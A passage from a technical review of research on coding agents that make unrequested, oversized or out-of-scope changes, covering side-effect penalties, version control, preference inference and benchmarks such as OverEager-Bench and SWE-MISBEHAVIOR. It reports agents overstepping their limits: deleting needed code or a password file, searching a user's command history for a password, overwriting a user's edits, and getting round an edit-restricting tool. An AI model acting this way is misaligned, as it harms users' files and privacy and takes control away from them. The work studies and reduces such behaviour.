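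Researchers have rarely used formal penalties of this kind with coding agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that studies of unrequested changes by agents built on language models have mostly dealt with evaluation. There are a few exceptions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to choose among candidate patches, and found that stricter settings made the choices safer but left fewer issues solved. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied several agents editing a shared repository. They found that a penalty for harm cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% but also made the agents help each other less. Feedback from failing tests reduced harm without reducing help.

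*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether agents make later tasks harder. It uses 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from their own. The request, agent and hidden tests were the same both times, so the difference in results measures the effect of building on the agent's own work.

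Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer changes when they started from their own work than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when a change counted as complete only if all the tests for earlier changes also passed. About two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed some of those earlier tests, and most of the gap came from these. When the earlier tests all passed and the agent had not already solved the next task by accident, agents did about as well from their own work as from the developers' code (2.7 points better, with a margin of error that included no difference).

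This is encouraging for simple measures of deviation. In these projects, a patch that broke no earlier tests did not measurably hinder the next task, so counting broken tests would have captured most of the harm. But the relevant tests were hidden from the agents, and an agent at work can count only the tests it has. The changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' patches, and each sequence had only three. A confusing design might cause problems only after more changes.

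### When the right edit carries the penalty

In variant B, where the test is obsolete, the right edit is to change its expected fee from 0 to 10. The code and test are the same as in variant A, so the three later tasks give the same scores. Changing `< 5` to `<= 5` still scores 1, although it now reverses the library's policy. Correcting the test scores 1 − λ/3, the same as deleting it, because the suite no longer fails when a fee is charged on day 5.

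Raising or lowering λ doesn't help. For any λ above 0, the wrong edit comes first, and at 0 they all tie.

The agent could add a fourth later task, which requires the program to still charge 10 on day 5. Reversing the policy and correcting the test would then each spoil one task, leaving a tie. To rank the right edit first, the agent has to remove the obsolete task from the list, which it can do only if it already knows that the test is obsolete. The penalty therefore can't determine whether the code or the test is wrong.

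Attainable utility preservation counts gains as well as losses, which adds to the problem. After the correction, the suite can detect a program that fails to charge on day 5, which it could not do before, and this improvement would count as a second deviation.

Lindner and colleagues make the general version of this objection. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases. If the penalty treats all waste alike, the system may choose to release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. A designer can weight effects differently, but must then specify which effects are good, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Some researchers instead try to learn people's preferences about effects from the way they have already arranged the environment.

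The difficulty also appears when users ask agents to remove things. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can clear obsolete code out of a repository, and they sometimes delete too little or too much. On one task, the model DeepSeek kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and even added a matching method to restore it. On another, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to check that the interface was gone. That test passed, but an existing group of tests began to fail. All seven models in the study broke something that had worked. A stronger penalty on change might have stopped Kimi's deletion, but it would also have further discouraged DeepSeek from removing the obsolete method.

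Lindner and colleagues suggest a better use for a high penalty, as a sign that the agent should ask a person. This would help if the agent in variant B were about to edit the test, because the lost task would prompt it to ask, or to check the documentation and the latest commit. It would not help an agent that went straight to `<= 5`, because that edit has no penalty. An agent should therefore look for evidence about the policy before it scores any edits.

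### Reversibility through version control

Most projects use a version control system such as Git, which stores every committed version of the files and can restore any of them. One could therefore argue that an agent's edits are harmless, because a single command undoes them.

The formulas partly support this. If one step restores the baseline, every other state is at most one step farther away than it was. The relative reachability deviation is then at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. If γ is 1, so that only permanent losses count, the deviation is zero for every edit that someone can revert. Attainable utility preservation also penalises easily reversed actions only lightly, as the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues shows. By these measures, deleting the late-fee test incurs almost no penalty.

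But reachability assumes that someone knows what to restore and takes the shortest route to it. A maintainer who doesn't know that the negative-days check has disappeared will not restore it, however easy that would be. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, only 1.9% of the tasks that began from code already failing earlier tests ended with all the tests passing, even though every one of those failures was reversible in principle. The agents could not see those tests and had no instructions to repair old failures, and no human reviewed their work, so a well-run project should do better.

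Reverting also takes more work as time passes. If a patch contains both the fix for day 5 and the loss of the error, restoring the old version brings back the original fault. If other developers have since built on the patch, someone has to separate their work from the mistake.

Reverting a commit doesn't undo what happened while the program was in use. Suppose an agent reverses the four-day policy in variant B and the library runs the new version for a month. Reverting the commit corrects the function, but the library still has to find the borrowers who should have paid and decide whether to charge them. In variant A, a rewrite that drops the error hides bad dates from the report until somebody restores the check, and staff may have acted on incomplete reports by then. Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* makes the same point about a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment.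 The designers can correct the robot's instructions immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

Version control also has no copy of edits a user hasn't committed, and projects usually keep password files out of it on purpose. An agent that deletes such a file, as happened in Qu and colleagues' tidying experiment, may have removed the only copy.

Commands can have effects outside the files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) discusses shell commands that send data over a network or reveal private information in their output, and warns that a script may do more than its name suggests. Restoring the repository does not bring back data that has left the machine. The paper's system asks for approval of each command before its effects become permanent, and uses a snapshot to undo the rest.

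An agent can therefore treat edits to committed files as low-risk while they are on a branch (a parallel copy of the project's history) that nobody else uses. It should be much more careful before it merges the branch, releases the program, changes a live database or deletes a file that version control doesn't track. It can also make a later reversal more likely to succeed by putting unrelated edits in separate commits and telling the user which behaviour has changed.

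## Treating the code base as evidence of what people want

A penalty on change does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, so it ranked the wrong edit first when the late-fee test was obsolete. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to infer what people want instead. They observe that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so part of it is already arranged to their liking. The robot can use that arrangement as evidence of what to leave alone.

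### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this into a calculation. It describes each state *s* by a list of features *f(s)*, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · *f(s)*. The robot doesn't know the weights θ. It estimates them as follows:

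1. Assume that Alice acted for *T* steps before the robot arrived. She usually chose the action with the best prospects under θ, but chose almost at random when the options were about equally good.
2. Take one possible past, a sequence of *T* steps that ends in the observed state *s₀*, and calculate its probability under a given θ.
3. Add up the probabilities of all such pasts. The total is *p(s₀ | θ)*, the probability that Alice would have left the room as the robot found it.
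4. Adjust θ to make this probability as high as possible, with a mild preference for weights near zero.

The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus λ times the reward for the task it was given.

An example with invented numbers shows why *T* matters. Suppose an indifferent Alice would break the vase on half of her trips across the room, and a careful Alice on one trip in a hundred. After one trip, the probability that the vase is intact is 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.99 if she is careful, so an intact vase is only weak evidence that she cares. After ten trips, the probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.90, so if the vase is still intact, the robot can be nearly sure that she cares.

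Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives in small gridworlds.

| World | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward covers it | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
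| Train needs a battery, and the task reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second world, the robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. In the battery worlds, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. Because one battery was already gone and the train was still running, RLSP inferred that Alice wanted it to run.

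RLSP failed in the last world because Alice's shortest route never went near the vase. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and walked through the vase. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, so it avoided breaking it.

The robot's success in the apple world also shows a risk. It saw two apples in a basket and started harvesting, although nobody had asked it to. Shah and colleagues are not sure that this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. A coding agent could likewise infer too much from a half-finished feature and work on that instead of its assigned task.

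The researchers also varied the *T* that the robot assumed. If it was too short, the robot stayed unsure of what Alice wanted. If it was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but underestimated her interest in apples, because gathering only two apples in 100 steps suggests little interest in them.

Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly how its world responds to every action, that a designer has listed the relevant features by hand, and that the world is small enough to enumerate, and they describe these assumptions as unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these assumptions by training neural networks to choose the features and to simulate backwards from the observed state. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, their algorithm learned to balance fairly well, though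 it sometimes fell over. For simple running, a cruder method that just favoured states resembling the snapshot sometimes did better.

### Reading a repository the same way

This applies to code only by analogy, since the experiments involved simulated robots and no agent could enumerate every history that might have produced a repository. But the basic inference still holds, because developers have already shaped a repository to suit their needs.

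Take the error for negative days. The function contains an explicit check, and the report module contains code to handle the resulting error. Suppose an agent starts out undecided about whether the authors cared about this error, and gives it a probability of 0.5. Suppose too that authors who cared would have written both pieces of code with probability 0.9, and authors who didn't care with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

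*P*(cared | code) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 9 to 1. The check alone would be weaker evidence, because programmers and language models often add input checks out of habit. If the likelihoods for a check with no caller were 0.9 and 0.6, the result would be only 0.6. The caller strengthens the evidence because somebody had to decide what the report should do with a bad date.

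Software engineers have long used code as evidence in a similar way. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues infer programmers' beliefs from source code and look for contradictions between them. For example, a line that divides by `z` implies that its author believed `z` was never zero. If a nearby line allows for `z` being zero, one of the two is probably a mistake, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The late-fee function and its failing test contradict each other in the same way.

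An intact vase is weak evidence of what Alice wants if she never walked past it, and the same is true of code behaviour that no caller has triggered. `late_fee(5.5)` returns 10, but if every caller passes whole days, nobody has had a reason to change that result, so its survival is weak evidence of what the library's developers want. Behaviour that has survived several rewrites of the function is better evidence, because developers had the chance to remove it and didn't. These opportunities matter more than age, and newness doesn't show that nobody cares about the code. In a case from Cuadron and Gupta, an agent made that mistake when it redesigned decorators because they were new.

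The request is also evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues point out that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping things as they are, whereas people give a robot a task because they want something to change. Their algorithm adds the inferred reward to the reward for the task, but they suggest that a robot might do better to tell the person about the conflict and ask.

### What commit history and review comments add

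RLSP has to simulate the past because it is given only one state. Version control keeps the earlier states, so a coding agent can look them up. This history is enough to tell variants A and B apart, because only variant B has the commit that shortened the free period. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) describes a tool that lets an agent search commit messages by keyword, then open a commit to read its full patch and any linked bug reports.

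Most bugs have useful history, but not all. In *HAFixAgent*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used `git blame` on faulty lines and found a commit for 71.1% of 854 Java bugs and 87.4% of 501 Python bugs. The fixes for the remaining bugs only added lines, so there was no existing line to look up. An agent would face the same problem if somebody had already deleted the negative-days check, and would have to search older patches for it. The last commit to touch a line may also be uninformative, for example if it only changed the spacing.

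Giving a repair agent this history raised the number of bugs it repaired by 4.4% in Java and 1.1% in Python with the strongest model tested, and by up to 64.3% with weaker models. These figures don't measure whether the agent preserved other behaviour.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*. They collected 453 large patches in which an agent had broken tests that used to pass. Their tool split each patch into smaller commits, each with a message, then ran the broken tests at various points to find the commit that probably caused the failure. Other agents tried to repair the damage with and without this reconstructed history. A repair counted as successful only if it fixed every broken test and broke no others.

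With the history, success rates rose for four of the six models, stayed level for one and fell slightly for one. All six fixed the original failures more often, but five also broke other tests more often. For example, GPT-6-Luna fixed all the target tests in 79.3% of attempts with the history and 70.7% without it, but it also caused regressions in 43.3% of attempts, compared with 34.0%. The history evidently helped the agents find the fault but didn't make them more careful elsewhere.

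A commit message can help an agent understand why a piece of code is there. In pydantic-xml, for example, an earlier patch had added a call that marked a piece of input as processed but also erased its contents too soon. Without the commit history, one agent deleted the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. When it had the history, the agent learned from the commit message why the call was there and moved it so that it ran after the program had read the contents.

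A wrong message can mislead an agent. In another project, poethepoet, a patch had deleted some necessary line breaks, and the message described them as redundant. Jiang and colleagues' tool had generated that message from the patch, so the reason it gave for the change was a guess. One agent found the deletion and repeatedly proposed restoring the line breaks, but it kept doubting this fix because of the message and ran out of steps without changing anything.

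Even accurate commit messages often record only what changed. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes adding labelled lines that record constraints, rejected alternatives and warnings for later editors. In one example, the line for a deliberately broad error handler reads "do not narrow without verifying upstream behavior". A similar line about the report module would have made the negative-days constraint explicit. Stetsenko has not tested the proposal. It may matter more as agents write more of the history that other agents read, because badly organised commits could become poor input for later work, as *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) suggests.

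Review comments can be stronger evidence than the code itself. Suppose a reviewer asked whether `late_fee` should return 0 for negative days instead of raising an error, and the author replied that the report needs the error. The exchange shows that the author considered the alternative and rejected it. Review comments are usually stored on a hosting site such as GitHub, not in the Git repository, so an agent with only a local copy may never see them.

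### Bugs, dead code and abandoned choices

RLSP assumes that Alice rarely passes up a much better option, but repositories often contain things nobody wants. A serious bug can last for years because nobody notices it. In variant A, an agent that took `< 5` as evidence of the library's policy would conclude that borrowers get four free days.

Dead code is another exception. The program no longer needs it, but it survives because deleting it takes effort and might break something. Lindner, Shah and colleagues mention a similar problem in the home, where Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot can't tell from the mess how tidy he wants it. They also acknowledge that their model assumes a single person arranged the environment, whereas many people shape a repository, at different times and with different aims. In variant B, the function reflects the current policy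 and the test reflects the previous one, so no single policy explains both.

*RepoClean* tests how well agents distinguish code a project still needs from code its developers have abandoned. For each of 200 tasks, the researchers took code that developers had deleted from a Python project and put it back into a newer version, which made at least one group of tests fail. The agent had to find the obsolete code and remove it without damaging the current program. On average, the correct solution deleted 257 lines across 16 files.

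The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 23% of the tasks. Agents both kept obsolete code and deleted code still in use, as in the DeepSeek and Kimi cases above. In 113 tasks, some test files passed at the start. In 115 of the 791 runs on those tasks, across all seven models, the agent made at least one of the passing files fail. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also repaired a failing file.

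The researchers also tested three models on 40 tasks with the cleanup instructions replaced by a general request to fix the repository. The share of obsolete lines that the agents deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. The drop is not clearly a failure, because the new request also told the agents to avoid unrelated edits, and a user who asks for a repair may not want hundreds of lines removed. But it suggests that agents tend to leave old code in place unless asked to remove it.

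*RepoClean* is harder than ordinary maintenance in one respect, because the researchers removed the project's Git history, which would have shown that developers had deliberately deleted this code. The agents had to judge from a single state, as RLSP does. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the limits of reading the code alone than about what an agent with full access could do.

### Edits that a user makes during the task

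A user's latest edit is normally among the best evidence of what they want. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. The paper's own experiment examines a difficult case, in which the edit conflicts with the task the user set.

The researchers gave nine models 200 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user made a plausible but wrong edit to a few lines there and sent a message about it, up to three times per task. The researchers checked that the task's tests still failed when they combined the edit with the developers' own fix, so an agent could not succeed by leaving the edit in place and applying the usual fix around it.

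The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. When models failed tasks they had solved without interference, they left the user's conflicting code active 63.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced the conflicting code with something else that was wrong.

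The interruption itself did little harm. The average success rate of seven models changed by 0.1 points when the simulated user made small edits that fitted the task, but fell by 7.2 points when the edits conflicted. Telling the agents about a conflicting edit didn't reliably help. Three of the four models tested both ways did slightly worse when told.

These results do not show that agents should overrule users more often. The score depends only on the tests, so an agent that silently overwrote the user's work received full credit, and stopping to point out the conflict earned no credit. In a real session, the edit might mean the user has changed their mind about the task.

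The experiment also doesn't measure whether harmless edits survive. Suppose the user raises the late fee from 10 to 12 while the agent is repairing the boundary. If the agent then overwrites the file with a version it read earlier, the new fee disappears, and a test of the boundary alone would still pass. Rereading the file just before each edit would prevent this and let the agent notice a conflict and tell the user.

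## Keeping the edit small and within scope

An agent that rewrites a whole file to fix one line risks breaking everything else in the file, including any edit the user has just made. Code that the agent leaves alone usually behaves as it did before, so the agent can use the size of an edit to estimate how much behaviour it preserves. It can measure that size without running the program, finding the callers or knowing what the programmers wanted.

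Over-editing means changing more code than a correct fix needs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger changes took longer to review and were more likely to contain defects.

### Measuring over-editing

Measuring over-editing requires knowing how small a correct fix could be, so Zhu and colleagues planted the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions that had correct solutions and tests, and added one or two small bugs to each, such as changing `<` to `<=`. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. Their example of a 60-line repair to a one-line bug came from GPT-5.4.

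The minimal fix, called the gold fix, is then to undo the planted bugs. In half the tasks it changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it never changes more than two lines.

Let *C* be the broken code, *G* the code after the gold fix and *M* the code that the model returns. The distance *d(X, Y)* is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn *X* into *Y*, divided by the number of tokens in the longer of the two. The excess distance is

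*E* = *d(M, C)* − *d(G, C)*

Suppose the broken function has 40 tokens and the gold fix replaces one of them, so the gold fix scores 1/40, or 0.025. The model returns a 60-token version that differs from the broken code by 25 token changes, so it scores 25/60, or 0.417. The excess is 0.417 − 0.025 = 0.392. An excess of zero means the model's edit was the same size as the gold fix. Zhu and colleagues average the excess over passing repairs only, because otherwise a model could score well by changing nothing.

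The measure agrees with developers' judgments of how faithful an edit is. Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing the scores. When a majority judged one repair more faithful to the original, that repair had the lower excess 96.9% of the time. However, a high score does not always mean that the model over-edited. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, an annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes, and could not decide on the other four.

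Models that repair more bugs do not always make smaller edits. Without extra reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8% of the functions with an average excess of 0.070. GPT-5.5 repaired 80.8% with an average excess of 0.299, more than four times as high. Extra reasoning reduced over-editing for some models and increased it for others. These models' successors may behave differently.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the unnecessary code in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Nearly two-thirds added defensive checks or fallbacks, and a similar share re-solved the whole task instead of repairing the existing solution. About a third (34.7%) changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one of these, the original function wrote each processor-use measurement on its own line in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function write all the measurements as a single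 list. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would probably have failed.

### Asking for a smaller edit

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of a prompt on 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. One ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With the added instruction, the excess fell in every combination, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

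The restriction improves the repairs, which is a little surprising. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra words lead a model to treat the existing code as evidence to preserve rather than a draft to improve. A model that keeps the original code also has fewer chances to introduce new mistakes.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further in a test on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Telling the model to edit at most three lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged. Asking it to locate the bug before fixing it cut the excess only to 0.050 but gave the highest pass rate of the five prompts.

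Asking for a small edit can also make a repair less likely to be correct. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, told GPT-4 to make minimal changes when repairing programs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The share of repairs that were both correct and as small as the reference fix rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the share that were correct at all fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. GPT-4 is an old model, and the same request slightly improved its repairs in Python.

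### Training models to edit less

Ordinary training may be one reason models over-edit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for the good ones. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a complete rewrite receives the same reward as a one-line fix, so training does not favor the smaller edit.

Ke and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. They trained one copy with a reward for correctness alone and another with a reward that also accounted for edit size. In the table, a repair is minimal if it changed no more lines than the reference fix.

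| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training the model only for correctness made it better at repairing code but much worse at leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Adding edit size to the reward removed this side effect without reducing the improvement in repair.

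The combined reward, which the paper calls edit-aware, is 0 for a wrong repair and, for a correct one, 1 minus a penalty that grows with the size of the edit relative to other correct attempts at the same bug. The penalty applies only when enough attempts are correct (80% in the best setting). Below that level, the model can make edits of any size without penalty while it learns to fix the bug.

One of the test functions should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The broken version rounds halves the wrong way but handles everything else correctly. The model trained with the edit-aware reward swapped the two rounding operations and changed nothing else. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function, and its version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

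Zhu and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, with a harsher rule. A failed repair scored −0.2 and a passing one scored 0.1 minus its excess, *E*, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. On kinds of bug not seen in training, the model repaired 78.2% with an average excess of 0.050. A copy trained to imitate the gold fixes repaired 93.2% of the familiar kinds of bug but 45.8% of the new ones, and became worse at general programming.

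The reinforcement-trained model also made smaller edits on real Java bugs, averaging 35.3 tokens instead of 51.9, and it repaired about as many bugs as before (7.0% compared with 7.4%). Both research groups trained small models to repair single functions, and neither tested an agent that edits a whole project.

### Where edit size misleads

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much behaviour it changes, and even a large edit can change none. Half of the functions that Zhu and colleagues broke were one token away from correct, yet every bug they planted made at least one test fail. The late-fee function is another example.

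| Edit to `late_fee` | Tokens changed | Inputs whose result changes |
|---|---|---|
| `< 5` becomes `<= 5` | 1 | 5 |
| `< 5` becomes `< 6` | 1 | Everything from 5 up to, but not including, 6 |
| `ValueError` becomes `TypeError` | 1 | Every negative number |
| The last three lines become `return 0 if days < 5 else 10` | 6 | None |
| A new line, `if days == 5: return 0` | 7 | 5 |

Judged by size alone, the change of error type looks as safe as the correct fix in variant A, but it could crash the report module. The rewrite of the last three lines looks six times as risky but doesn't change the code's behavior. The mismatch between size and risk grows with the number of callers. Changing one token in a function that a hundred others use can affect all of them. Renaming a local variable throughout a long function is a larger edit, but it affects no callers. An agent has to read the callers or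 compare the old and new outputs to tell such edits apart.

An agent can't tell from the size of an edit whether the code or the test is wrong, and a penalty on side effects has the same limitation. In the late-fee example, correcting either one means changing a single token.

GPT-5.5 labeled all 8,195 passing repairs in Zhu and colleagues' study, and the labels roughly indicate how reliable the proxy is.

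| Excess distance | Repairs labelled as changing outputs or side effects |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | 1.6% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 17.9% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 29.3% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 36.4% |

The share of edits labelled as changing the function's behaviour rises most, from 1.6% to 17.9%, between edits with no unnecessary tokens and those with the fewest. Any excess is therefore a reason to check what else changed, but a huge edit is only slightly more likely to have changed the function's behaviour than a moderate one. A model assigned these labels by reading the edits, not by running the programs, and five models that labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

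On a real project nobody has a gold fix for comparison. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* describes a method that works without one, by removing parts of a finished patch to find out which were necessary. Before finishing, an agent could similarly undo each of its edits in turn, rerun the tests and discard any edit that made no difference to the results.

Tests may be too weak to show why an edit matters. In the Django task that Yu and colleagues examined, the original test passed whether or not the patch converted the password to text, so an agent that used that test to prune its patch would have removed a necessary line. It would be safer for the agent to prune only the edits it can't justify from the request, the documentation or the callers.

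### When no edit is needed

Sometimes the right response to a bug report is to leave the code unchanged. A colleague may have already fixed the bug, or the report may be a duplicate. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports.

The FixedBench benchmark measures whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the developers' fix in place before the agent receives the bug report. The agent should leave the program as it is, although it may edit tests, comments and documentation. In the main experiment, the project was ready to run and its latest commit contained the fix, so the evidence was easy to find. Even so, the agents changed the correct code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

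The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table gives the share of tasks in which two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

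Telling an agent to reproduce the bug did not help unless the prompt also allowed it to stop. In about 80% of runs with either of the last two prompts, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed, but with the third prompt it often edited the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents are biased towards action, probably because nearly all their training tasks require a patch. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

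When Sonnet 4.6 received only the bug report and made needless edits, it changed code unrelated to the reported bug in 87.1% of runs and made a change with no effect on the program in 47.1%. It looked at the project's history in 63.8% of the runs where it left the code alone, compared with 31.4% of the runs with needless edits. A second model labelled these runs and made some mistakes, so the percentages are approximate.

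Removing the history and leaving the agents to set up the project themselves lowered the rate of correct restraint to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a test that showed the bug was fixed raised the rates to 72.7% and 70.0%. Evidence in the repository clearly helps, but it helped these models less than permission to do nothing did.

Permission to do nothing can also make agents more likely to leave a partly fixed bug in place. Gloaguen and colleagues built 150 further tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug, so the code still needed to change. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to do nothing, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

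The agents seem to have taken a recent fix as proof that the bug was resolved. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of these bugs when it started from the failed repair, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original code. Allowing agents to leave the code unchanged didn't reduce success on bugs that nobody had tried to fix, so the harm was limited to cases where the evidence was misleading. An agent that finds a recent fix should therefore test it on the reported case and a few neighbouring ones before deciding that no change is needed.

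The late-fee example is harder in one respect, because in variant B the test fails even though the function is already correct. An agent prompted to reproduce the problem will see the test fail and may conclude that the code needs a fix. Permission to leave the code alone helps here only if the agent also considers that the test might be wrong.

### Files and actions outside the request

An agent can keep its edit to one token and still do damage by deleting a file or changing a setting. Qu and colleagues consider an action out of scope if the user has not authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive. For example, if a user asks an agent to deploy a program and the agent searches the user's command history for a password, the search is out of scope even though it changes nothing.

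To classify an agent's actions as in or out of scope, a researcher must set the limits in advance and would naturally state them in the prompt. For their benchmark, OverEager-Bench, Qu and colleagues tested whether stating the limits affects the result. They wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, which differed only in whether the prompt included a section on the scope of the user's consent.

In this comparison, Claude Code overstepped in none of the tasks with the declaration and in 13 of the 76 (17.1%) without it. It was running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the out-of-scope rate rose from 3.9% with the declaration to 15.8% without it.

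Both versions of each task had the same files, request and limits. If the agent had been inferring the limits from the files and request, removing the declaration should have made little difference. The jump suggests that in those 13 tasks it had stayed within the limits because the prompt stated them. A benchmark that states the limits therefore mainly measures whether an agent can follow a declaration, which users seldom write.

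Agents may still infer some limits on their own. GLM-4.6 stayed within the limits in the other 63 tasks without any declaration, though some of those tasks may have given it little reason to exceed them. A declaration also adds information, and a careful colleague would act more cautiously after reading one. The size of the effect is uncertain. Across the full benchmark of 500 tasks, which also varied the prompt style and the clutter in the files, the difference for the same agent and model shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues regard the larger figure, which came from tasks they had picked by hand, as an upper limit.

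The software around the model mattered more. On the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of tasks when run in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before it continues. Excluding runs that timed out, OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others. The automatic judge was somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, it flagged all 19 that human reviewers considered out of scope and six that they did not.

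*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found similar behaviour in about 7,400 routine tasks, such as completing a function or moving it to another file. When asked only to run or test a function, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash modified unrelated files in 30% of cases and made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 53%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 created unrequested files in 79% of these tasks. Many of those were draft or test scripts, which are less serious than a changed function, but the user still has to clean them up.

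The researchers then tried to reduce this. General rules in the prompt, such as a reminder to inspect the relevant files first, slightly raised the average rate of misbehaviour for one agent, smolagents, and slightly lowered it for OpenHands. A combination of rules and special tools chosen for each task cut the rate by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. One of the tools can modify only the body of a single function, so an agent that uses it can't change the rest of the file by accident. OpenHands could still get around this restriction by using its ordinary editor.

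These results are consistent if a limit's effect depends on how specific it is. A declaration that names what the agent may edit leaves little to interpret, and a tool that can edit only one function leaves even less. A general reminder to be careful leaves the agent with the difficult task of working out the limit itself.

### Overreach in real sessions

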